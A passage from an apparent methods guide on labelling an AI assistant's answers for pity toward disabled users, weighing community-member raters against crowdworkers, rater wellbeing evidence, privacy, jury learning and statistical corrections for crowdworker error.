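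The company could instead collect three ratings for each training answer and add more wherever the three members disagree. This would also miss some divided answers. If half of the community objects to an answer, three randomly chosen members will still all agree a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). The company could catch some of these answers by also adding raters to a random sample of the unanimous ones.

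## The burden on raters and how to limit it

Collecting extra ratings on the answers that divide members would give the same 40 people more work. The extra work would also be less pleasant than the rest, since at least one member has already objected to each of those answers.

### What the work asks of members

In the check described earlier, members flagged 15% of 200 answers as pitying. At that rate, a member who rates 250 answers would read about 38 pitying ones. A member may have heard the same thing from a stranger that morning, while a crowdworker can treat the answers as examples of a rule. There is only indirect evidence for the common argument that this makes labelling harder on members. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites studies that link constant exposure to hate speech with low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma in the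 people who experience it, but it found no earlier research on how hate speech affects raters.

Much of the work can also fall on very few people. Suppose four of the 40 volunteers are blind, and 300 of the 2,000 answers concern screen readers, white canes or guide dogs. To get even four blind raters per answer, all four must read all 300. That takes each person ten hours, and the company will need the same four people again when it changes the model.

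Members may also have to explain their labels. Telling the company's staff why "well done" can be condescending takes longer than choosing a label, and a company that pays per label doesn't pay for that extra time. Munir and colleagues required at least 50 words of explanation for each of ten posts, but they paid by the hour. Their preparatory conversation also led people to disclose discrimination, and Munir and colleagues describe this emotional labour as a burden on the workers.

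And all this effort may change nothing. The company could collect 10,000 labels, keep its threshold at 0.8 and release the same assistant.

### What researchers have measured

The most detailed evidence on psychological harm comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts, images and videos may stay on a platform. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression.

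The team also studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area and compared them with 26 data labellers and technical support workers whose jobs didn't normally involve distressing material. Trained interviewers assessed both groups.

| Measure | Moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
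| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 58% | 27% |

The questionnaire indicated probable PTSD in five of the 19 moderators, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The international figures come from questionnaires alone, so they probably overstate how many people would receive a diagnosis. Nobody measured the moderators' health before they took the job, so the study can't show that the work caused their symptoms. Three months later, the two US groups no longer differed in depression, though interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe.

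The number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content didn't reliably predict their symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues think this may be because few of them spent more than about four hours a day on it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, did find a link between distress and how often moderators saw such content. They surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, so self-selection is a smaller worry than usual. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who hardly differed from those who saw it less often. But the survey counted whatever moderators found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more things distressing.

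Moderators often see child abuse and terrorism, so these rates are a poor guide to the effect of reading pitying remarks. Two projects surveyed people who labelled text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), raters judged the toxicity of machine-written text and regularly reported how the work affected them compared with similar tasks without negative language. In their most negative answers, 30% said it harmed their wellbeing "much more" and 32% "a bit more". In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters tested a chatbot against written rules. People who tried to provoke it reported a more negative effect than similar work would have had in only 2.3% of 533 surveys, and people who rated its dialogues did so in 6.2% of 209.

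Part of this gap may come from how reports of harm were counted. Someone with a 2.3% chance of reporting harm in each survey has a 21% chance of reporting it at least once in ten surveys. The researchers in the chatbot project suggest that mixing harmful and harmless rules and letting people skip tasks helped, but they didn't test this.

None of these four studies compared members of targeted groups with outsiders. In the chatbot project, 81% of the raters were White and 84% heterosexual, so few of them would have been the targets of racist or homophobic text. Members plausibly suffer more from this work, but these studies don't measure whether they do. The projects that recruited members appear not to have published wellbeing surveys of their raters, so there is little evidence of what members think of taking part. Half of the slur study's raters never finished, which could reflect distress,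 boredom or lack of time.

### Crowdworkers are harmed too

Handing the work to crowdworkers may only move the harm to people with less support. Díaz and colleagues report that crowdworkers often can't tell beforehand that a job contains disturbing material, and that non-disclosure agreements can stop them from talking about it even to get help. This silence may affect their health. In Gauthier's international sample, people who had told fewer others about their work had more severe symptoms, although feeling worse may also lead people to talk less.

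In a survey of 160 US data workers published by the Alphabet Workers Union and the Communications Workers of America, only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and describes PTSD and substance dependency among them. According to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, an Equidem survey of 76 workers recorded 60 separate incidents of psychological harm. These reports show that serious harm occurs but not how common it is, because unions and campaigners may hear most from workers who have a grievance, and one person can report several incidents.

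Some crowdworkers are also disabled. Díaz and colleagues note that many people do crowdwork because health problems or disability limit them to working from home. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 16% for the share of the world's population that is disabled. At that rate, a group of 40 crowdworkers would include about six disabled people. They would read the same pitying answers as the members, perhaps for a third of the pay, without having chosen the subject. The company should name the subject in the job listing and pay people who leave early for the work they have done.

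Excluding members for their own good would also take away their say over how the assistant talks to them. A member may find the work unpleasant and still want to do it. Muhumuza and colleagues want targeted communities to label content about themselves, but only by choice, with fair pay, clear warnings and mental health support. Their argument is ethical, and they didn't test any of these conditions, but it seems right that the member should decide.

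### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

| Safeguard | Evidence that it protects raters | Possible cost to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of harmful items | Customary, untested | Too few violations to measure errors |
| Time limits | Indirect and mixed | Fewer answers covered |
| Right to skip | Customary, untested | Missing objections |
| Content warnings | Tested outside labelling, with no drop in distress | Some people may decline |
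| Counselling and similar support | Mixed, from a survey of moderators | Little or none |
| Higher pay | Untested as a protection | More false claims of membership |

To apply their 30% cap, Goyal and colleagues counted a comment as likely toxic if Perspective API, an automatic tool, scored it above 0.6. They acknowledge that the tool makes mistakes. It gave 0.38 to the "jus' sayin'" comment that every African American rater called toxic, and 0.44 to a comment about gay priests that four of five LGBTQ raters called toxic and no control rater did. A cap based on such a tool can let through comments that only community members recognise as harmful.

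A 30% cap would not help the invented company, because only about 15% of its answers are pitying. A lower cap would make its estimate of the crowdworkers' miss rate less precise. If the cap cut the pitying answers in the members' sample from 30 to 10 and crowdworkers missed three of them, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%, compared with 17% to 48% for nine misses out of 30.

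**Time limits.** *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) says simple precautions are enough to protect raters' mental health, including a three-hour daily limit, regular breaks and meetings where people can raise problems. That claim is too confident, because Gauthier's international moderators averaged three hours a day on distressing content and nearly half scored above the cut-off for depression. Their material was worse than most text, but these figures are no reason to think three hours is safe. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) also recommends daily limits, and suggests spreading difficult items across a team. Kim and colleagues capped DisaBench sessions at 60 to 90 minutes but did not test whether this helped.

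In the chatbot project, raters had to read a dialogue before they could decide to skip it, so skipping came too late to prevent exposure. DisaBench's raters could hand back a whole category that affected them strongly, which avoids some of that exposure. But the people who skip may be the ones most likely to object. Suppose 20 of 40 members would object to an answer, and 30% of those 20 skip it, compared with 10% of the others. The company then records 14 objections among 32 ratings, or 44% instead of 50%. It should record skips separately and report the range for the true share, which here runs from 35% if none of the eight who skipped would have objected to 55% if all of them would have.

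**Warnings.** *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, pooled experiments on content warnings. According to a summary by Life in Mind, an Australian mental health site, warnings had no meaningful effect on how people felt about the material or whether they avoided it, and made them more distressed beforehand. The company should still describe the work before members sign up, because they can't consent to work they don't know about, but it shouldn't treat the description as protection.

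**Support.** In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less distress. The service may still reduce distress, since distressed people have more reason to use it, which could hide the benefit. Moderators who worried about the service's confidentiality were considerably more distressed, so employers should pay for an independent service that doesn't report to them. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only two works that discussed emotional support for raters.

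### Identity data and control over labels

In Goyal's study, the vendor kept the raters' identity details, and the researchers received only pseudonymous ratings. The raters knew that their identity had determined their group. The invented company could likewise have the organisation hold the list of names. The company then couldn't ask a member about a strange label directly, but the organisation could pass the question on.

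Removing raters' names doesn't always keep their votes private. If the company publishes that all three blind members of a group objected to the white cane reply, it reveals how each of them voted. It could avoid this by reporting results only for subgroups of at least five, but then readers wouldn't learn that the blind members agreed.

The DisaBench paper names all five of its raters, so publishing individual labels would have let readers guess who gave which label. Kim and colleagues withheld those labels, so outsiders can't check the agreement scores or try other ways of settling the disputes. The team also kept no individual data from its workshops.

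Consent should also cover what happens after members label. The company can delete a member's labels at any time, but a classifier already trained on them will still reflect them until the company retrains it. If one of 40 members withdraws, the company loses about 2.5% of its labels, and if that member is one of the four who are blind, it also loses a quarter of the labels from blind raters. The company may therefore be tempted to discourage withdrawal, so it should put the terms in writing before anyone starts. The terms should also require the company to tell members which answers it changed because of their labels and to explain each time it overruled them.

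### A limit for the 40 members

The company could let the organisation limit each member's total hours. The table assumes two minutes per rating, five ratings per answer, and pity in 15% of answers.

| Limit per member | Pitying answers each reads | Answers covered if all 40 finish | Answers covered if 20 finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 480 | 240 |
| 4 hours | 18 | 960 | 480 |
| 6 hours | 27 | 1,440 | 720 |
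| 8.3 hours | 38 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

A limit of four hours seems a reasonable start, split into one-hour sessions a week apart. The weekly gap is based on Spence and DeMarco's finding about daily exposure, which is suggestive at best. Members could then cover just under half of the 2,000 answers. The limit should include time for discussion and for explaining the rule. If that takes one of the four hours, coverage falls to 720 answers.

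The limit constrains the smallest groups most. The four blind members could supply 480 ratings in total, fewer than two for each of the 300 answers about sight. The company should recruit more blind people through another organisation rather than raise the limit.

Giving members the answers that most need their judgement would make better use of their time, but would also make the work harder on them. If half of the selected answers were pitying, a member would read 60 of them in four hours instead of 18. The chatbot project began with strict limits on harmful examples and raised them only if raters didn't report harm. The company could do the same, asking members after each session how the work affected them and lowering the limit if their responses get worse.

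## Using both kinds of rater in one project

The 40 members can give the invented company at most four hours each, or 160 hours in total, which is enough to label just under half of the 2,000 answers. The company can get more from those hours by leaving most of the labelling to crowdworkers or a language model and asking members to do the work the others can't.

### Members label a reference set

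In the simplest mixed design, members write the rule and label a random sample of answers, and crowdworkers or a model label the rest. The company can show raters some of the members' labelled answers as examples and mix the others, unmarked, into the raters' work to test their accuracy. It shouldn't use the same answer for both, because a rater who remembers the example will look more accurate than they are.

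A few labelled examples can add a lot to a written rule. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model wrote programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Adding 16 human labels per topic to the written guidelines raised agreement with human assessors (alpha) by 0.096 to 0.166. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels probably helped because the guidelines didn't settle where one grade ends and the next begins. The choice of examples mattered more than their number, since labels for the three top search results changed alpha by at most 0.031.

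Judging search relevance is less personal than judging pity, so the gain may not be the same size here. But the company could easily copy the method by showing raters a clear violation, a mild violation, a friendly remark that just passes and a plainly harmless answer before adding more examples.

### Sending members the answers likely to divide the groups

Members could also label only the answers on which they are likely to disagree with crowdworkers. The company would have to pick these answers before any member has read them.

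One way to use both kinds of rater is to send community members every answer that mentions their group. In a rough test using data from Goyal and colleagues, 71% of the comments on which the African American and control pools disagreed mentioned an identity, so this method would catch most of the disputes. But it would also send members about half (49.5%) of the comments to which both pools gave the same average rating.

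Goyal and colleagues don't report how often the comments between these extremes mentioned an identity. The table applies their figures, under two assumptions, to 2,000 comments, of which 248 (12.4%) are disputed.

| Assumption | Comments sent to members | Disputes caught | Disputes caught by sending as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% of all other comments mention an identity | 1,043 | 176 | 129 |
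| Two thirds of all comments mention an identity | 1,333 | 176 | 165 |

The second row is probably more accurate for this dataset, because the researchers aimed for about that share. If so, the method hardly beats chance. It could do better on ordinary text, where fewer comments mention an identity. But it suits the invented company badly, because many of the assistant's answers mention a wheelchair without pity, and the pitying "It's inspiring that you still travel" doesn't mention disability.

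A model could instead predict from the text whether raters will disagree. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, trained a small language model to do this on five datasets, covering subjects such as offensiveness, politeness and moral dilemmas. Its F1 score for predicting any disagreement ranged from 0 to 75 out of 100. In a second test, the model predicted how much raters disagreed. Adding each rater's demographics to the text raised F1 from 66 to 86 on offensive posts but lowered it from 52 to 51 on statements about social norms. The version with demographics repeated each text once for every rater, which Wan and colleagues suggest may explain part of the improvement. They propose using such predictions to decide how many raters a text needs and from which groups, but they didn't test this.

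Predicted disagreement may also be the wrong basis for choosing which answers members label. If the company already knows that members split evenly on an answer, another member's label adds little. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates real disagreement among people from a model's uncertainty about what people think. A model predicted how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, and Lail then used extra human labels on a tenth of the pairs.

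| How to choose the pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Where the model is most ignorant | 15.0 |
| Where people have given the fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Where total uncertainty is highest | 8.2 |

Error here means the total gap between the predicted and real shares of each label. The simple count did about as well as the statistical method, so the company might not need the statistics. It should ignore the model's confidence scores, which averaged above 90 out of 100 even though its predictions were poor.

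The company can't rely on any of these predictions to send the railway answer to members. All five crowdworkers passed it, and a model that treats "inspiring" as a compliment may pass it with just as much confidence. The company has to compare the two groups' labels on a random sample to find such answers. If most answers flagged only by members contain praise for an ordinary activity, it can send members every answer that contains praise. It should also keep sending them some random answers so that it can discover other blind spots.

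### Revising the rule where models disagree

Members' hours may go further if they improve the rule itself. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested ways to turn a few hours of expert work into a better codebook, meaning a set of written labelling rules. Their project sorts what tutors say to pupils into 29 teaching moves, or none. Two experts had written an early codebook and then spent six months improving it. The researchers went back to the early version:

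1. Six language models from different companies used it to label 6,595 remarks.
2. The researchers picked 120 remarks on which the models disagreed.
3. Each expert labelled 60 of them and explained every choice, without seeing the models' labels.
4. A language model rewrote the codebook using these labels and explanations.

The researchers also tried having the experts edit a model's proposed changes, or answer a model's questions about unclear rules. They then had the six models apply each codebook to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled.

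| Codebook | Extra time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | None | 53.4% |
| Experts edit a model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answer a model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | Six months of part-time work | 57.8% |

The last two rows make the method look faster than it is. The experts did the 2.8 hours of labelling after the six-month project, on which each estimated spending about 300 hours. They already knew which distinctions were hard, and they had also supplied the gold labels. Models applied every codebook in the test, so the rewritten version might help human crowdworkers less than it helped the models. The test also covered only one project with two experts.

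The comparison of the three kinds of expert input is more useful because the same people did all three, although in a fixed order and partly on different labels. Editing a model's draft barely helped. The invented company should therefore ask members to label difficult answers and give their reasons, rather than approve a rule that a model has rewritten. Two members could do as much as these experts did within their four-hour limits. The company should add some answers that members flagged but every model passed, because models that make the same mistake won't disagree about it.

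### Matched raters and an arbitrator

In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues divided the work by subject. Medical professionals judged whether a chatbot had broken medical rules, and fact-checkers judged dialogues about public debate. When testers had tried to make the chatbot attack a demographic group, people of the same race or gender as that group judged the result. Each dialogue went through up to three steps:

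1. Two raters separately choose one of four ratings, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explain their choice.
2. If their ratings are two or more steps apart, a third rater with the same expertise or background reads the dialogue and both explanations.
3. This arbitrator adds a rating and an explanation, and the project keeps all three.

The project covered 8,360 dialogues and took 1,622 hours of rating, at just under six minutes per rating. The dialogues were long, averaging 16 turns.

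The evidence for matching raters to the group is weaker than the paper's headline figures suggest. Those figures are 45% for in-group raters and 30% for out-group raters, but the paper's tables give 38% or 39% for out-group raters, and about 40% for hate speech and for stereotypes separately. The gap is therefore probably nearer 6 points than 15. It was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes.

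The raters' explanations are more encouraging for the invented company. In the sample that Weidinger and colleagues read, in-group raters were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, and calling a disabled person inspiring for taking a train is an example of both.

In STAR, arbitrators usually weighed both explanations instead of just picking a side. They often identified an unclear term in the rule, such as "promotes", which may or may not cover a story that contains a stereotype. But nobody tested whether a second arbitrator would have reached the same verdict, or whether the verdicts matched what most of the group thought. STAR's arrangement still seems better than the one in DisaBench, where one person without a disability settled every dispute.

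The company should send an answer to an arbitrator whenever the two raters disagree about whether it broke the rule, even if their ratings are only one step apart. In STAR, nobody arbitrated when one rater chose "probably broke the rule" and the other chose "probably didn't." Mild pity is likely to produce many such pairs.

### Predicting how a chosen panel would vote

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer choose whose judgement counts after the labels have come in. Their method has four steps:

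1. Collect labels together with information about each rater's background.
2. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would label a new text.
3. Choose the make-up of a jury, for instance twelve seats with six for women.
4. Fill the seats at random with raters who fit, predict their labels and take the average. Repeat this 100 times and use the middle result.

The jury learning paper used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The predictions of a standard model, which makes one prediction per comment, differed from an individual rater's label by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. The improvement was larger for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

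A version given raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning individuals' habits, as in the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues. The method therefore needs a good number of labels from each member it imitates.

Sixteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, which changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions on average, mostly on contested comments. The choice of jury therefore matters, but this doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because no real jury of people with those backgrounds voted. The nearest check used 550 comments, each rated by ten people who had not been chosen as a panel. The method's prediction of their average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

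The reply praising a user for learning to use a white cane shows how much the seats can matter. Suppose all blind jurors would object to it, as would one in six of the others. The expected number of objections from twelve jurors, b of them blind, is

objections = b + (12 − b)/6

With four blind jurors this is 5.3 and the reply passes, but a fifth would raise it to 6.2, and a majority would object. The company can't add a fifth because it has only four blind volunteers, and the researchers' software doesn't allow more seats than there are people in the dataset to fill them.

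Whoever chooses the jury can therefore decide close cases in advance. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could deliberately leave a group out, or blame the jury for decisions that are the company's responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up. The invented company should also let the organisation choose it. Even then, the company would have to store sensitive details about each member, and a blind person's explanation couldn't change the jurors' votes, because those votes are predicted.

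### Correcting the crowdworkers' total

Sometimes the company only needs to know how often the assistant breaks the rule. Suppose it updates the assistant, and crowdworkers flag 20% of 2,000 new answers. Members and crowdworkers then both label another 300 answers drawn at random from the same source.

| | Crowdworkers flag | Crowdworkers pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members flag | 18% | 11% | 29% |
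| Members pass | 3% | 68% | 71% |
| Total | 21% | 79% | 100% |

In this sample the crowdworkers' rate is 8 points too low by the members' standard, so the company adds 8 points to the rate from the larger set:

corrected rate = 20% + (29% − 21%) = 28%

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) developed this kind of correction for model predictions, but the arithmetic is the same for crowdworkers' labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the result is unbiased even if the cheap labels are biased.

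The margin of error has two sources, the crowdworkers' rate on 2,000 answers and the gap measured on 300. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for the variance, which leads to

margin = 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/2,000 + (0.11 + 0.03 − 0.08²)/300) = 4.5 points

The 300 member labels alone would give 29%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71/300) = 5.1 points

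More than 2,000 crowdworker labels narrow the margin by only 0.6 points. The large set makes the first source of error tiny, but the company still has to estimate the gap between the two groups from the same 300 answers, and the groups disagree on 14% of them. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of gold labels needed falls by roughly R², the square of the correlation between the crowdworker labels and the gold ones. Here the correlation is 0.64, so the reduction can't be much more than 40%.

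To get most of that saving, the company has to give the crowdworkers' labels less than full weight. The best weight here is about 0.62:

weighted estimate = 29% + 0.62 × (20% − 21%) = 28.4%

The margin is then 4.1 points, which the company could also reach with about 470 member labels and no crowdworkers. Even unlimited crowdworker labels would reduce it only to 3.9 points.

Giving the crowdworkers' labels full weight can make the estimate less precise. If the groups disagreed on 22% of answers with the same 8-point gap, the margin of error at full weight would be 5.5 points, wider than with the members' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a weight that adjusts to the quality of the cheap labels to prevent this.

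The correction makes sense when the company is already paying for crowdworkers' labels to train a classifier. It isn't a good reason to hire crowdworkers, because their labels cost a third as much as members' labels. At that price, 2,300 crowdworker labels cost as much as 767 member labels, but here they replace about 170.

It also corrects only the total. At the rates in the table, crowdworkers passed about 220 of the 2,000 answers that members would have flagged, and the company still doesn't know which ones.

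The 8-point gap may not hold for the next version of the assistant, either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than measuring one, because a judge may make different errors on each. If the next version replaces open pity with praise, crowdworkers will probably miss more of what members object to, so their uncorrected total could fall even if members object as often as before. The company needs a new sample labelled by both groups for each version it compares.

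### Choosing between the routes

Before it runs a pilot, a developer can already compare the two routes on what it knows.

| | Favours members' own judgements | Favours crowdworkers with the community's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Members can't yet explain why they object | Members agree on a rule and can explain most borderline cases |
| The community | Nobody has the authority to write rules for it | An organisation can write the rules and amend them |
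| The task | Subtle remarks about the group | Plain violations, or answers on other subjects |
| The budget | A few hundred answers, or a test set | Many thousands of answers, which spread the cost of writing and checking the rule |

The first two rows should matter more than the budget. Without a rule that strangers can apply, more cheap labels only repeat the same error. If nobody can speak for the community, the company would be writing the rule itself.

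The pilot should include two separate panels of members, because crowdworkers can't be expected to match one panel better than another panel does. Both panels and the crowdworkers label the same 300 random answers under the written rule. The company and the organisation should agree beforehand how large a gap they will accept.

| Pilot result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers match the first panel about as well as the second panel does | Crowdworkers label the rest, and members check a random sample |
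| Crowdworkers do worse, mainly on one kind of answer | Revise the rule and test it on new answers; if the gap remains, send that kind to members |
| Crowdworkers do worse, and nobody can describe the pattern | Members label as many answers as their time allows |
| The two panels hardly agree with each other | Return the rule to the organisation, or keep the full spread of members' views instead of a single label |

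Suppose the first panel flags 87 of the 300 answers, and the crowdworkers miss 33 of those, or 38%. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 28% to 48%. If the second panel misses only 20%, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the company should act on it. If the second panel misses 35%, most of the crowdworkers' apparent failure is disagreement among members, and replacing the crowdworkers would achieve little.

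The invented company would start with crowdworkers, because it has an organisation to write the rule and members can explain what is wrong with the railway answer. It could divide the 160 hours as follows.

| Members' work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write the rule and decide borderline cases | 50 |
| Label 300 pilot answers in two panels of three | 60 |
| Label 300 answers of the kinds that crowdworkers get wrong, with five ratings each | 50 |

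If fewer members finish than the company hopes, it should cut the last item first. It needs the pilot to know which answers to send to the members.
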